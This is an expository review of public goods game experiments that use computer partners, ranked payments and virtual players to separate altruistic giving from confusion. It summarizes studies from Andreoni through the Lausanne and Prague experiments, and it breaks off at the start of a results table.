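# Computer partners and hidden players in cooperation experiments: separating concern for others from confusion

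## Why giving in a public goods game does not show its motive

In a public goods game, each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put in a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Researchers use the game as a model of things like clean air or public broadcasting, which benefit everybody but which each person would rather let others pay for. Participants regularly give more than would earn them the most money, and researchers have long disagreed about why. Some take the giving as evidence that people care about what others receive. Others think that much of it comes from people who misread the game and would have kept their money had they understood it.

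Two kinds of experiment try to separate concern for others from confusion. In one, participants learn that the other members of their group are computer programs, which gain nothing from anybody's generosity. In the other, participants put coins into a "black box" with unknown returns, and nobody tells them that other players are involved. If people give just as much under these conditions, concern for others looks like a poor explanation of the giving. Critics have disputed the assumptions behind that inference, mainly by arguing that participants may expect something in return for giving.

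### The game and its payoffs

In the standard linear version, each of $N$ members starts with the same endowment $E$. Member $i$ gives an amount $c_i$ between zero and $E$, and earns

$$\pi_i = E - c_i + m\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N)$$

The number $m$ is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member, including the giver, receives for each unit put in the fund. If the experimenter multiplies the fund by $M$ before sharing it, then $m = M/N$. In *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, Ledyard (1993) traces the name to the economists Mark Isaac and James Walker.

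Each unit given changes the giver's own earnings by $m - 1$ and raises the others' combined earnings by $m(N-1)$. The game is a dilemma when $m$ is below 1, so that giving loses the giver money, and $mN$ is above 1, so that giving raises the group's total earnings.

For an example with numbers, take the game that Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, ran with groups of five. Each person had 60 tokens a round. A token kept paid its owner one cent, and a token in the fund paid every member half a cent, so the MPCR was 0.5. These are the earnings, in cents, at the extremes:

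| One member gives | Each of the other four gives | That member earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| 0 | 60 | 180 | 120 |
| 60 | 60 | 150 | 150 |

A member who gives everything earns 30 cents less than one who keeps everything, whether the others give nothing (30 cents instead of 60) or everything (150 instead of 180). Within a single round, keeping all 60 tokens is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. Yet all five members earn more if they all give everything (150 cents each) than if they all keep everything (60 cents each).

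### What participants do

Most groups give some of their endowment but not all of it. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 repeated games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Giving started at 49 percent of the endowment on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. In the ten-round games that Andreoni reviewed, it typically ended at 15 to 25 percent.

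People also give more when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is higher. In a 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas that Ledyard describes, groups of four gave 19 percent of their tokens at an MPCR of 0.3 and 57 percent at 0.75. Giving a dollar costs the giver 70 cents in the first case and 25 cents in the second, so either generosity or confusion could explain the difference. Generous people may give more when giving costs them less, and people who give by mistake have less reason to notice the mistake when it costs them less.

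Several motives could produce such numbers:

- Altruism, in the narrow sense, means caring about what the others earn. In Andreoni's game a token costs its giver half a cent and brings the other four people two cents between them. Anyone who values a cent in a stranger's pocket at more than a quarter of a cent in their own should give.
- Some people may take pleasure in the act of giving itself. Economists call this "warm glow".
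- Others may dislike unequal shares. The fund pays everyone the same, so differences in earnings come entirely from differences in what people kept, and a person who wants equal earnings will try to match the rest of the group.
- Conditional cooperation means giving more when others give more. The term describes behaviour and leaves the motive open: a wish for fair shares could produce it, and so could a mistaken belief that matching others is the way to earn most.
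- Strategic cooperation is giving now in order to get others to give later, out of self-interest.
- Confusion covers plain error and any misunderstanding of which choice earns the giver most.

These explanations do not all fit equally well. In a linear game, a person with a fixed taste for others' earnings, or for giving, should give everything or nothing, and should have no reason to stop after six rounds. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, therefore treat splitting an endowment as a sign of error, even for someone who enjoys giving. Strategic cooperation requires the same people to meet again, but Andreoni cites earlier experiments in which giving followed a similar course even though the experimenter reshuffled the groups every round.

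Two accounts can explain the same average curve, in which contributions start at about half the endowment and then decline. In the first, people who want fair shares start by giving what they optimistically expect others to give, find that some members give less, and cut back. In the second, people are unsure at first what pays, learn from their own earnings that giving costs them money, and cut back.

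### Why mistakes look like kindness

A selfish participant in this game does best by giving nothing, and nobody can give less than that, so every error raises giving. A participant who chose at random among the amounts from 0 to 60 tokens would give 30 on average, half the endowment, which is almost exactly what real groups give at the start.

If the best choice lay in the middle of the range, people who gave too much and people who gave too little would partly cancel each other out. Andreoni notes that experiments with this structure, such as those on competition among a few firms, come much closer to the theory's predictions. But they can also miss kindness. In an earlier public goods experiment with a middle optimum, Andreoni compared two conditions that should differ only if people are altruistic or enjoy giving. The results differed between conditions, but neither result differed significantly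 from the selfish prediction, so he could have concluded that kindness was absent if he had run only one.

Experimenters can also raise the MPCR above 1, so that giving everything is best for both the giver and the group. Burton-Chellew and West found ten such games, with 255 participants, and giving in them began at only 66 percent. Spite or confusion could explain why people held back a third of their money, but altruism cannot, because giving it would have earned everyone more.

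Palfrey and Prisbrey found far less error. They gave each participant a new private value for a kept token before every decision, so that giving sometimes earned them money and sometimes lost it. When giving was profitable, participants failed to give in just 4 percent of decisions. The simple rule that best described their behaviour was to give a token if keeping it was worth no more than 1.1 times what they would get back from the fund by giving it. A purely selfish person would use 1.0 instead. The rule misclassified 12.5 percent of decisions. Perhaps the changing values drew attention to a comparison that people overlook when they face the same numbers ten times in a row. The amount of error seems to depend a good deal on the design, so it is risky to apply an estimate from one experiment to another.

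### Taking the social consequences away

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) explains that interpreting giving as generosity assumes that participants understand what their choices do and make them because of the effects on other people. If so, participants should stop giving when their choices affect no one else, which an experimenter can test.

Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, call a version of the game built for this purpose an asocial control. Computer partners remove the social consequences, and the black box hides them. Either way the estimate comes from a subtraction:

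*giving from social motives = giving with people − giving where nobody can benefit*

Suppose participants give 50 percent of their endowment when they play with people and 20 percent in the control. The subtraction attributes 30 percentage points to social motives and 20 to confusion.

The main assumption is that confusion produces the same amount of giving in both versions. Houser and Kurzban, who used computer partners, state this openly in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), but nothing guarantees that it holds. If the control makes the incentives easier to see, people err less there, and the subtraction attributes some confused giving to social motives. If the control is stranger or more complicated than the ordinary game, people err more there, and the subtraction understates social motives. The control must also be free of social motives, because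 any kindness in it will be counted as error. The result of the subtraction combines altruism with warm glow and the wish for fair shares. Where the same people meet repeatedly, it also includes strategic cooperation, which involves no concern for others.

### Andreoni's ranked payments

When Ledyard listed nineteen variables that might affect giving, he put a question mark beside altruism and fairness because he did not believe anyone had yet measured their effect. Andreoni made the first systematic attempt to do so by keeping the other people in the game but removing the group's gain from cooperating.

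He assigned 40 economics students to each of three conditions. All played ten rounds of the 60-token game in groups of five, and he reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could build a reputation. One condition was the regular game. In the ranked-pay condition, participants made the same choices, but their cash depended on how their earnings ranked within the group: 95 cents for the highest, then 87, 80, 73 and 65. Because the fund pays all members equally, whoever gives least ranks first, and keeping everything remains the best choice. The five prizes always add up to four dollars, so giving can no longer make the group richer.

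Participants who are paid by rank also learn their rank, and that knowledge alone might help them understand the incentives better or make them focus on winning. So in a third condition, Andreoni showed participants their rank but paid them as in the regular game.

| | Regular | Regular pay with rank feedback | Ranked pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment given, round 1 | 56.0% | 45.8% | 32.7% |
| Endowment given, round 10 | 26.5% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
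| Endowment given, all rounds | 44.1% | 22.8% | 12.6% |
| Participants giving something, all rounds | 72.3% | 56.8% | 25.5% |

Andreoni separated the motives by counting givers instead of tokens. He classed those who still gave under ranked pay as confused. The rank-feedback condition differed only in how subjects were paid, so he attributed its additional givers to kindness, by which he meant any social motive. The further givers in the regular game could belong to either class. Averaged over the ten rounds, confusion accounted for 33 percent of cooperative choices and kindness for 43 percent, with 23 percent undecided. Kindness therefore accounts for between 43 and 67 percent, and Andreoni summarized cooperation as about half kindness and half confusion.

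Confusion accounted for 81 percent of cooperative choices in the first round, 27 percent in the fifth and 14 percent in the tenth, while kindness rose to about 60 percent by the middle of the game before falling again. Andreoni inferred that most participants had worked out the incentives by round five, and that the later decline came from kind people giving up on groups that did not reciprocate. These round-by-round figures are rough because each condition had only 40 people. In the first round, the undecided share came out negative because more people gave under rank feedback than in the regular game.

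When giving is measured in tokens, the motive for much more of it is uncertain. Participants gave 44.1 percent of their endowment in the regular game and 21.3 percentage points less, a drop of nearly half, when they could see their rank. The design cannot separate better understanding from weaker kindness as the cause of this drop.

Most of the known biases inflate the estimate of confusion. Ranked pay is harder to explain, so it may have caused errors that don't occur in the regular game. Participants can also still act out of kindness under ranked pay, by giving up a high rank so that someone else can have it. One participant kept everything for the first half of the game, then switched to giving everything to "give others a chance". He was one of three people still giving under ranked pay in the last round, and the method counted all three as confused.

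Houser and Kurzban objected that the bounds were loosest in the later rounds, where either kindness or confusion could explain about 38 percent of cooperation. They also objected that the ranked game was not directly comparable with the regular one. In their own experiment, they kept the regular payoffs and replaced the partners with computers.

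## Telling participants that their partners are computers

Houser and Kurzban had some students play an ordinary public goods game and others play it with computers as partners, and counted everything the students gave to the computers as confusion.

### One person and three computers

The participants were 52 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Twenty played the ordinary game in five groups of four, which stayed together for ten rounds. Each person had 50 tokens a round. As in Andreoni's game, a token was worth one cent if kept, and the MPCR was 0.5. The other 32 students played in the computer-partner condition. Houser and Kurzban told them that the three other "players" were robots following pre-set instructions, and that nothing they did would affect the robots' choices.

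The researchers ran the human groups first and used the results to program the computers. In every round, the three computers together gave three quarters of what the average human group had given, because they filled three of the four places. The human groups gave 124 of their 200 tokens on average in the first round, so the computers gave 93. Before choosing, each participant saw the computers' total for that round and a reminder that the computers would give it whatever the participant chose.

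In the first round, the computers' 93 tokens earned the participant 46.5 cents whatever the participant did. A participant who kept everything made 96.5 cents, and one who gave everything made 71.5 cents. On average, participants gave 23 tokens, or 46 percent of their endowment, which cost them 11.5 cents.

Houser and Kurzban announced the computers' total contribution in advance because it changed from round to round. A participant who learned it only afterwards might have mistaken a drop in that total for a response to their own choice.

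Over the ten rounds, participants gave 52.8 percent of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6 percent when they played with computers. The second figure is 54 percent of the first, so Houser and Kurzban attributed 54 percent of the giving in the ordinary game to confusion. They attributed the remaining 24.2 percentage points to social motives. Some of this remaining giving may also have been strategic cooperation, since the same four people played together in all ten rounds.

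Some of the confusion may have come from the way the fund pays out. In a questionnaire after the experiment, one participant said, "I received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange", and another mentioned the fund's "sure" return. The fund paid out reliably, but mostly because of what the other members put in. A participant who gave some tokens and then saw a good return could easily have credited it to their own tokens.

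This comparison has two weaknesses. Average giving was significantly higher with people than with computers in every round except the second, but the tests treated each person's contribution as independent. There were only five human groups, and the members of each could see and react to what the others gave. Houser and Kurzban also didn't randomly assign students to the two conditions they compared. In the first six sessions, they randomly divided students between the human groups and an earlier computer condition, in which the computers gave the same amount every round. They ran the published computer condition later, in three separate sessions. The data from the two computer conditions looked very similar, however, so a difference between the sessions probably doesn't explain the result.

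### The decline over ten rounds

The round-by-round figures are harder to interpret:

| Share of endowment given | Round 1 | Round 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 62% | 51% | −11 points |
| With computers, counted as confusion | 46% | 14% | −32 points |
| Difference, counted as social motives | 16 points | 37 points | +21 points |

Houser and Kurzban concluded that falling confusion could explain the whole decline in giving in the ordinary game, and that giving from social motives did not fall much. On their assumptions, giving from social motives more than doubled, while the share of all giving due to confusion fell from 74 percent to 27 percent.

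It is hard to see why social motives would have grown that much. The human groups were giving less over time, so people who wanted to match the others had reason to cut back. Strategic cooperators had no reason to give anything in the last round, because there were no later rounds to influence.

The subtraction can produce this kind of growth even if nobody becomes kinder. Suppose someone is willing to give 25 tokens to other people, but at first also gives 25 to computers by mistake. They may give people 25 tokens rather than 50, because the mistake and the generosity lead to the same choice. Subtracting the 25 tokens given to computers then leaves nothing to count as generosity. Once they understand the game, they give nothing to computers and still give 25 tokens to people, so all 25 count as generosity. If many participants were like this, they were generous from the start and the first-round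 estimate of 16 points was too low.

Confusion may also have lasted longer in the human groups. Participants with computer partners knew the others' total before they chose, so they only had to work out what to do with their own tokens. Participants in human groups learned the total after they chose, and had to separate the effect of their own choice from the effect of everyone else's. If so, some of the 37 points in the last round came from people who were still confused.

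Houser and Kurzban acknowledged that clearer incentives with computers might have led them to underestimate confusion. Andreoni's method was biased toward overestimating it, and they argued that the two results together made a strong case that confusion is important. But they also mention that participants in their own experiment may have wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy, or may not have believed the instructions. Any of these would make their estimate of confusion too high.

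Giving in the human groups also fell unusually little, by 11 points compared with 29.5 in Andreoni's regular game. If it had fallen as far as in Andreoni's game, the part assigned to social motives would have grown only from 16 points to about 18. With five groups, the small decline could be due to chance.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment* (2008), Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber disputed Houser and Kurzban's conclusion that falling confusion explains 100 percent of the decline in giving. They pointed out that this holds only if confused people learn at the same rate with computer partners as with human ones, whatever the other humans do. Confused people must also be as ready to imitate computers as humans, and as ready to imitate a number they see before choosing as one they see afterwards. Researchers cannot test these assumptions because they cannot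 observe confused giving separately in a human group. Bayer and colleagues therefore treated the 100 percent figure as an upper bound.

They ran their own experiment to find a lower bound. Sixty students at the University of Adelaide chose a number between 0 and 20 in each of 20 periods, and after each choice they saw only their own earnings. They did not know that the number was a contribution to a public goods game with three other people and an MPCR of 0.4. They could not work out the incentives or copy anybody, so they could learn only by trial and error. Their choices fell from 53.4 percent of the maximum to 35.7 percent.

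The same students then played the ordinary game with full instructions, as did 36 others who had not seen the first part. Contributions in the ordinary game fell from 57.7 to 16.6 percent. In linear fits, contributions fell by 0.18 tokens a period when the students knew nothing about the game and by 0.44 tokens when they knew the rules. Bayer and colleagues concluded that learning explained at least 41 percent of the decline (0.18 divided by 0.44). They called this a lower bound because even confused people who have read the rules should learn faster than people who know nothing. The true share could therefore lie between 41 and 100 percent, and both limits depend on untested assumptions about how confused people learn.

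### Programming and announcing the partners

Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe independently developed a similar control in *Detecting Other-Regarding Behavior with Virtual Players* (2000). They published it in a journal in 2003, a year after Houser and Kurzban's paper. Their "virtual player" is a programmed partner that repeats choices made earlier by a real person. *Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) explains how the method works and how Ferraro and Vossler adapted it to repeated games.

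The researchers randomly assign each participant to play either with people or with virtual players. In a game with a single round, participants choose without knowing what the others have done, so it matters little whose choices a virtual player repeats, and the researchers can draw an earlier participant at random. After each round of a repeated game, participants see what the others gave and may react to it, so both halves of the sample need to see the same contributions.

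Ferraro and Vossler solved this by giving every person in a human group a "twin". Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla play as a group. Ann's twin plays with two virtual players, one of which repeats Ben's choices round by round while the other repeats Carla's. Each twin sees the same contributions as the original person saw, at the same point in the game.

Houser and Kurzban's computers differed from human partners in two further ways, which Cotten and colleagues regard as design flaws. Participants learned what the computers would give before choosing, whereas members of human groups learned what their partners gave only afterwards. The computers also followed the average of all five human groups. Real groups vary, so a participant whose partners always follow the average never encounters a group in which giving collapses or holds up unusually well.

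The virtual-player method uses a sealed envelope in place of the advance announcement. Each participant has an envelope on the desk containing the virtual players' choices. After the game, participants may open it to check that these choices match the ones shown during play. The researchers can therefore show that the choices were fixed without revealing them early, but participants still have to trust the experimenter during play.

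Experimenters must also decide how to describe the programmed partners. Houser and Kurzban told participants only that the robots had pre-set instructions. Cotten and colleagues told participants that each virtual player would behave as a particular student had behaved in the same experiment. The second description explains where the numbers come from, but it may also encourage an unsure participant to treat them as advice, since a real student presumably had some reason for choosing them.

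Even if Ann and her twin were perfectly matched, the difference between the conditions would still include strategic cooperation. Ann could give in order to encourage Ben and Carla to give, but her twin has no such reason because the virtual players cannot react to what she gives.

### How much people give to virtual players

Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe ran a single round with 85 Cornell undergraduates, all taking introductory economics and all with previous experience in experiments. Each had $12 and belonged to a group of 21. Every dollar given to the fund paid each member 7 cents, up to a limit of $7 per member, so the group did best if it gave $100 in total, but each participant earned most by giving nothing. Participants gave an average of $2.14 to groups of people and $1.16 to groups of virtual players, or 54 percent as much.

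For the repeated game, Ferraro and Vossler recruited 160 undergraduates at Georgia State University and assigned half to play with people and half with virtual players. Participants played 25 rounds in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.5. Those playing with people contributed 32.5 percent of their endowment, while those playing with virtual players contributed 16.8 percent, or 52 percent as much.

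Cotten and colleagues then applied the method to an experiment that the economists Goeree, Holt and Laury had designed to measure altruism. Participants made ten separate decisions without learning the others' choices in between. Fifty-three students at the University of Tennessee took part, 23 playing with people and 30 with virtual players.

| Experiment | Rounds or decisions | Given with people | Given with computers | Share counted as confusion |
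|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban | 10 rounds | 52.8% | 28.6% | 54% |
| Ferraro and colleagues | 1 round | 17.8% | 9.7% | 54% |
| Ferraro and Vossler | 25 rounds | 32.5% | 16.8% | 52% |
| Cotten and colleagues | 10 separate decisions | 35% | 27% | about 75% |

Three of the four shares are close to one half, but participants gave computers about 10 percent of their endowment in one of these experiments and nearly 29 percent in another. The similar shares therefore don't mean that the same amount of confusion occurs in every public goods game.

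### Confused players follow cues

A participant who is unsure what to do may look for hints in the numbers on the screen. In *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Ferraro and Vossler (2010) found that confused participants took such hints from both the settings of the game and the behaviour of other players.

In Ferraro and Vossler's repeated game, the virtual players gave less over the rounds because the people they copied had done so. Participants who knew that their partners were virtual also gave less over the rounds. When Ferraro and Vossler modelled each person's choices over time, they found that the fall in the virtual players' earlier contributions accounted for most of this decline. Participants still gave 10 percent of their endowment in round 25. Ferraro and Vossler concluded that confusion does not disappear with repetition and that much of what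 looks like learning is people giving less because the rest of the group has given less.

A discussion with participants after an experiment suggested why they might do this. Many had mistaken the game for what economists call an assurance game, in which giving everything pays best if everyone else does the same, while giving nothing is safer but pays less. Somebody who believes this has a selfish reason to match what the others give, whether they are people or computers.

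Copying does not explain Houser and Kurzban's results nearly as well. Their computers gave 93 tokens in the first round and about 77 in the last, a fall of less than a fifth, while participants' giving fell by more than two thirds. Participants' giving also fell in much the same way in the earlier version, where the computers' contributions never changed. Most of the decline looks like real learning, and knowing the computers' total in advance may have made the learning easier. Cotten and colleagues partly attribute the disagreement between the two experiments to Houser and Kurzban's unusual human groups, but those groups cannot explain why giving fell so steeply among people playing with computers.

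The Tennessee experiment gives clearer evidence that confused people respond to the settings of the game. In each decision, participants divided 25 tokens between keeping and giving. They earned 5 cents for each token they kept, while each token they gave returned 2 or 4 cents to them and paid every other group member between 2 and 12 cents, depending on the decision. Participants always lost money by giving, but Goeree, Holt and Laury reasoned that altruists would give more when it helped others more.

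Four of the decisions used groups of two and returned 4 cents to the giver, so the only thing that varied was the partner's gain:

| Partner's gain per token | Tokens given to a person | Tokens given to a virtual player | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 5.2 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 cents | 10.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 6 cents | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 cents | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.5 |

Participants gave more than twice as much to a person when the person's gain rose from 2 to 12 cents. Giving to virtual players rose almost as much, although nobody received the money, so the increase in giving to people is not good evidence of altruism by itself. The difference between the two columns, which is supposed to measure social motives, does not increase steadily. With 23 people in one condition and 30 in the other, each difference is imprecise, but the two patterns are strikingly similar.

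Cotten and colleagues also estimated how much participants would pay to increase a partner's earnings by a dollar. In the model that allowed for both altruism and warm glow, they would pay about 15 cents for a person and 16 cents for a virtual player, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cotten and colleagues argue that the method had measured confusion about how the partner's gain affected the participant's own earnings.

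Confusion may also explain much of the well-known tendency to give more when the MPCR is higher. In groups of four, Cotten and colleagues compared a decision in which each token given paid everyone 2 cents (an MPCR of 0.4) with one in which it paid everyone 4 cents (an MPCR of 0.8). At the higher MPCR, participants gave 4.7 more tokens with people and 5.0 more with virtual players. Part of this increase may have occurred because mistakes cost less, since giving a token cost the giver 3 cents in the first decision and 1 cent in the second. A lower cost cannot explain the results in the table, where giving a token always cost the giver 1 cent.

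### Why confusion is not just noise

When confused people respond to the settings of a game, their giving changes with whatever the experimenter changes. A researcher who raises other people's gains and sees more giving cannot tell from this alone whether participants cared about those gains or misunderstood them. If confused people chose at random instead, they would raise average giving by about the same amount in every version of the game, and the extra would cancel out when researchers compared two versions.

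Comparisons between groups have the same problem if some groups are more confused than others. In the Cornell experiment, women gave 92 cents more than men when they played with people, but they also gave $1.24 more than men to virtual players, so the first difference does not show that women were more generous. After subtracting what each sex gave to virtual players, Cotten and colleagues were left with 93 cents for men and 61 cents for women. They limit this finding to their sample, and 85 people divided by sex and condition are too few to support a general claim about men and women.

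Cue-following also makes the subtraction less reliable. Houser and Kurzban assumed that confused giving did not depend on what the rest of the group had given. They knew of no evidence about such an effect and expected it to be small, but Ferraro and Vossler found a substantial one. A control must therefore show participants the same contributions as the ordinary game, which is the purpose of the twins. Even then, the subtraction is accurate only if people take cues from programmed partners as readily as from human ones. If they trust human choices more, it will understate confusion.

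In a human group, one person's confusion can also change what others give. Cotten and colleagues describe how this might speed up the decline. Some members give less, confused members follow them, and conditional cooperators respond to the larger fall by giving less too. Virtual players don't react to anybody, so this chain cannot develop in the control. The subtraction would therefore attribute some of the chain's effects to changes in social motives, although confusion helped cause them.

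Researchers often identify conditional cooperators by checking whether a person's giving follows what the others gave in the previous round. Bayer and colleagues found this pattern in 32 of their 60 participants during the ordinary game, but in only four of the same 60 when they were choosing numbers without knowing what the numbers meant. They took this as evidence that confusion does not produce the pattern, but when choosing those numbers, participants could not see anyone else's choices, so they had nothing to copy. Ferraro and Vossler's participants could see their partners' contributions, and their own giving followed those contributions even though the partners were virtual.

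## Matching the contributions of computers

In an ordinary game, what people give depends partly on what they expect others to give, so it is hard to tell how they would respond to a particular contribution. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided this problem by using the strategy method, which asks participants in advance how much they would give for each possible average contribution of the others. Half of the participants said they would give more if others gave more, and many researchers took answers like these as evidence that people want fair shares. Later experiments found very similar answers when people were asked the same questions about computer partners.

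### The contribution table

Fischbacher and colleagues had 44 students at the University of Zurich play a single round in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and the MPCR was 0.4. The students first chose a contribution without knowing what anyone else would give. They then filled in a table with 21 entries, one for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20 tokens.

To give students a reason to take every entry seriously, the experimenters calculated each group's earnings from one randomly chosen member's table and the other three members' single contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member had written 5 in the entry for 6. The fund held 23 tokens and paid everyone 9.2, so the fourth earned 15 + 9.2 = 24.2 tokens. Writing 0 instead would have earned them 20 + 7.2 = 27.2. Each token given costs the giver 0.6 tokens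 however much the others give, so a student who only wanted to earn the most should have written 0 in all 21 entries.

Thirteen students did so, and Fischbacher and colleagues called them free riders. The researchers classed another 22 as conditional cooperators because their contributions showed a clear upward trend as the others' average rose, despite small dips. Only four of these matched the average exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and only 11.9 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the average they were responding to. Another six students showed a hump-shaped pattern, roughly matching the others up to 10 tokens and then giving less as the average rose further. The last three fitted none of these types.

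The design excluded several explanations for the rising tables. Students played only once, which ruled out strategic cooperation. They also didn't have to guess what others would do, because each entry specified it. Simple altruism and warm glow don't explain the rise either, since a token always costs the giver 0.6 and pays each of the others 0.4, so these motives would lead people to give the same amount in every entry.

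A wish for equal earnings fits much better. A person who gives four tokens less than the others' average earns four tokens more than they do on average. Giving one more token costs that person 0.6 tokens and reduces the lead by one token. Anyone willing to make that trade will keep giving until they reach the average, and then stop. Reciprocity, or answering kindness with kindness, could also make the contributions in the table rise with the others' average. Confusion seemed unlikely because every student had correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs.

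Most conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the average, so Fischbacher and colleagues also expected giving to decline in repeated games even if nobody's preferences changed.

In a 2004 follow-up, Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that confusion accounted for at most 17.5 percent of giving. Cotten and colleagues suggested treating that figure as a minimum, because confused people who copy others would fill in the contribution table the same way as people who want fair shares, giving more as others give more.

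### The same table with computer partners

To distinguish confused copying from fairness, Ferraro and Vossler had 40 people fill in the table with computers as partners. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West did the same with 72 people in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016). In both experiments, about half of the participants were conditional cooperators with computers, roughly the same share as in earlier experiments with people.

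Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West also found that behaviour with computers was correlated with behaviour with people, and argued that differences in understanding could explain both. But both teams had to compare their tables for computer partners with tables that other participants had filled in for human partners in earlier studies, so they couldn't see how any one person's answers changed with the type of partner.

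In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin had 845 people at the University of Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. They used the same endowment and MPCR as the Zurich experiment and paid participants for both games. They told participants that each computer would choose a number from 0 to 20 at random and that only the participant would earn anything. Before playing with computers, participants had to click a button confirming they understood that they were "in a group with the computer only".

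| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Others | 15% | 15% |
| Average entry in the table | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |

Participants gave computers 89 percent as much as they gave people. The average correlation between a participant's entries and the partners' contributions was 0.68 with people and about 0.6 with computers.

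Repeating answers from one table to the next can't explain why so many people matched computers. Some participants completed one table before they knew there would be another, so their first tables offer a cleaner comparison. Among those who began with people, 74 percent were conditional cooperators and the average entry was 7.1 tokens, compared with 73 percent and 6.0 tokens among those who began with computers.

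Of the 638 people who were conditional cooperators with humans, 550 were also conditional cooperators with computers, and only 61 gave computers nothing. The Lausanne researchers regarded these 61, or 7 percent of the whole sample, as the only participants who behaved as fair-minded people would if they understood the game. Another 9 percent gave nothing to either kind of partner.

The 7 percent figure depends on a strict definition that excluded anyone who gave a computer even one token in one entry. The definition of a conditional cooperator was much looser. It relied mainly on a correlation, which measures how consistently a person's giving rises but not how steeply, so somebody whose entries rose from 0 to 20 with people and from 0 to 2 with computers could count as a conditional cooperator with both. Only 24 percent of those who gave anything to people filled in an identical table for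 computers, so most distinguished between the two at least a little.

However, most of these adjustments must have been small or have cancelled out. The average entry fell by 0.8 tokens. If the 61 people who gave computers nothing had given humans about the average amount, their change alone would account for roughly 0.5 of that. The remaining 0.3 or so would leave only a small average reduction among everyone else.

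The control questions in these experiments did not prevent people from matching the computers' contributions. A compulsory quiz does not seem to prevent it either. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, cite a later experiment in which participants answered every quiz question correctly but still gave more to computers when the computers contributed more.

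### What matching a computer can rule out

A computer has no earnings to equalize and no kindness to repay, so a person who knowingly matches its contributions can't be doing so out of fairness towards it. It is harder to conclude that the same person matches humans for reasons unrelated to fairness, because that assumes that matching has the same cause in both cases.

A participant may want fair shares but also mistakenly believe that matching the others' contributions pays best. This person would fill in a rising table for both people and computers. The table for computers shows the mistake, but we can't infer from it what the person would do with human partners once the mistake was corrected. The Lausanne results are therefore strong evidence that a rising table is not enough to identify a fair-minded person, but weaker evidence about how many fair-minded people there are.

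People might also match computers because of the way experimenters ask the question. Someone who has to give 21 separate answers may reasonably suppose that the answers ought to differ. The Lausanne researchers tested how much the presentation mattered by filling in the tables beforehand for some participants, who could overwrite any entry. These were the results with computer partners:

| Entries shown at the start | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
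|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 124 | 76% | 11% |
| All 0 | 64 | 58% | 30% |
| All 20 | 64 | 81% | 2% |

Participants could change the numbers for free, so anyone with a clear view of how much to give should have ended up with the same table in all three versions. Many evidently had no such view, yet most participants who started with zeros replaced them with a rising pattern, even though keeping the zeros would have earned them the most money.

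Matching could also be a habit. In daily life, people often decide how much to give to a collection or how much to help by looking at what others do, and they may follow the same rule in a laboratory game without asking whether it makes sense there. The Lausanne researchers accept this possibility, but note that their participants read dry technical instructions and did not interact with lifelike robots. They also argue that a habit people apply by mistake to computers could just as easily be applied by mistake in a one-off game with anonymous strangers. If so, the table doesn't measure what people want for others in either case.

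That is a good reason not to treat each entry as a considered preference. But habit is different from confusion about the payoffs. A person may know that giving nothing pays best and still feel uncomfortable giving less than everyone else.

Some participants may have doubted that their partners were computers, even though the laboratory had told them so and forbids deception. The Lausanne researchers reply that participants could equally suspect that their supposedly human partners were computers. But both doubts would make the two conditions seem more alike to participants, so the experiment would understate the effect of having human partners.

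### Splitting conditional cooperation into parts

Another way to find out why people match is to keep every partner human and change what the numbers in the table mean. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, did this with 191 participants in Prague. Real people received the money in every version, so participants didn't have to wonder who, if anyone, would benefit from their giving.

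Participants played in groups of four, and each had 10 tokens. Katuščák and Miklánek set the MPCR at 0.75, which is unusually high, because they wanted many conditional cooperators to study. To reduce confusion, they avoided the word "invest", which might make giving sound like a risky way to earn money, and let participants try out different contributions on a screen that showed everyone's earnings.

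Each participant then filled in four tables, in an order that varied from person to person:

- In the standard table, participants responded to the average of what their three partners had chosen to give.
- In another, the partners' contributions were copied from three people outside the group. The partners had not chosen these amounts, so participants had no kindness to repay.
- In another, a computer picked the partners' contributions at random. Participants then had no human choices to imitate, but a partner with a high contribution still earned less than one with a low contribution.
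- In the last, a computer again picked the partners' contributions at random, but participants responded to the average of three other random numbers. That average told them nothing about what their partners had given or would earn.

Katuščák and Miklánek measured how steeply average giving rose in each table. A slope of 0.5 means participants gave half a token more for every extra token in the average they were shown.

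| Participants responded to | Slope | Conditional cooperators | Motive removed at this step | Share of the original slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' own choices | 0.495 | 57.6% | | |
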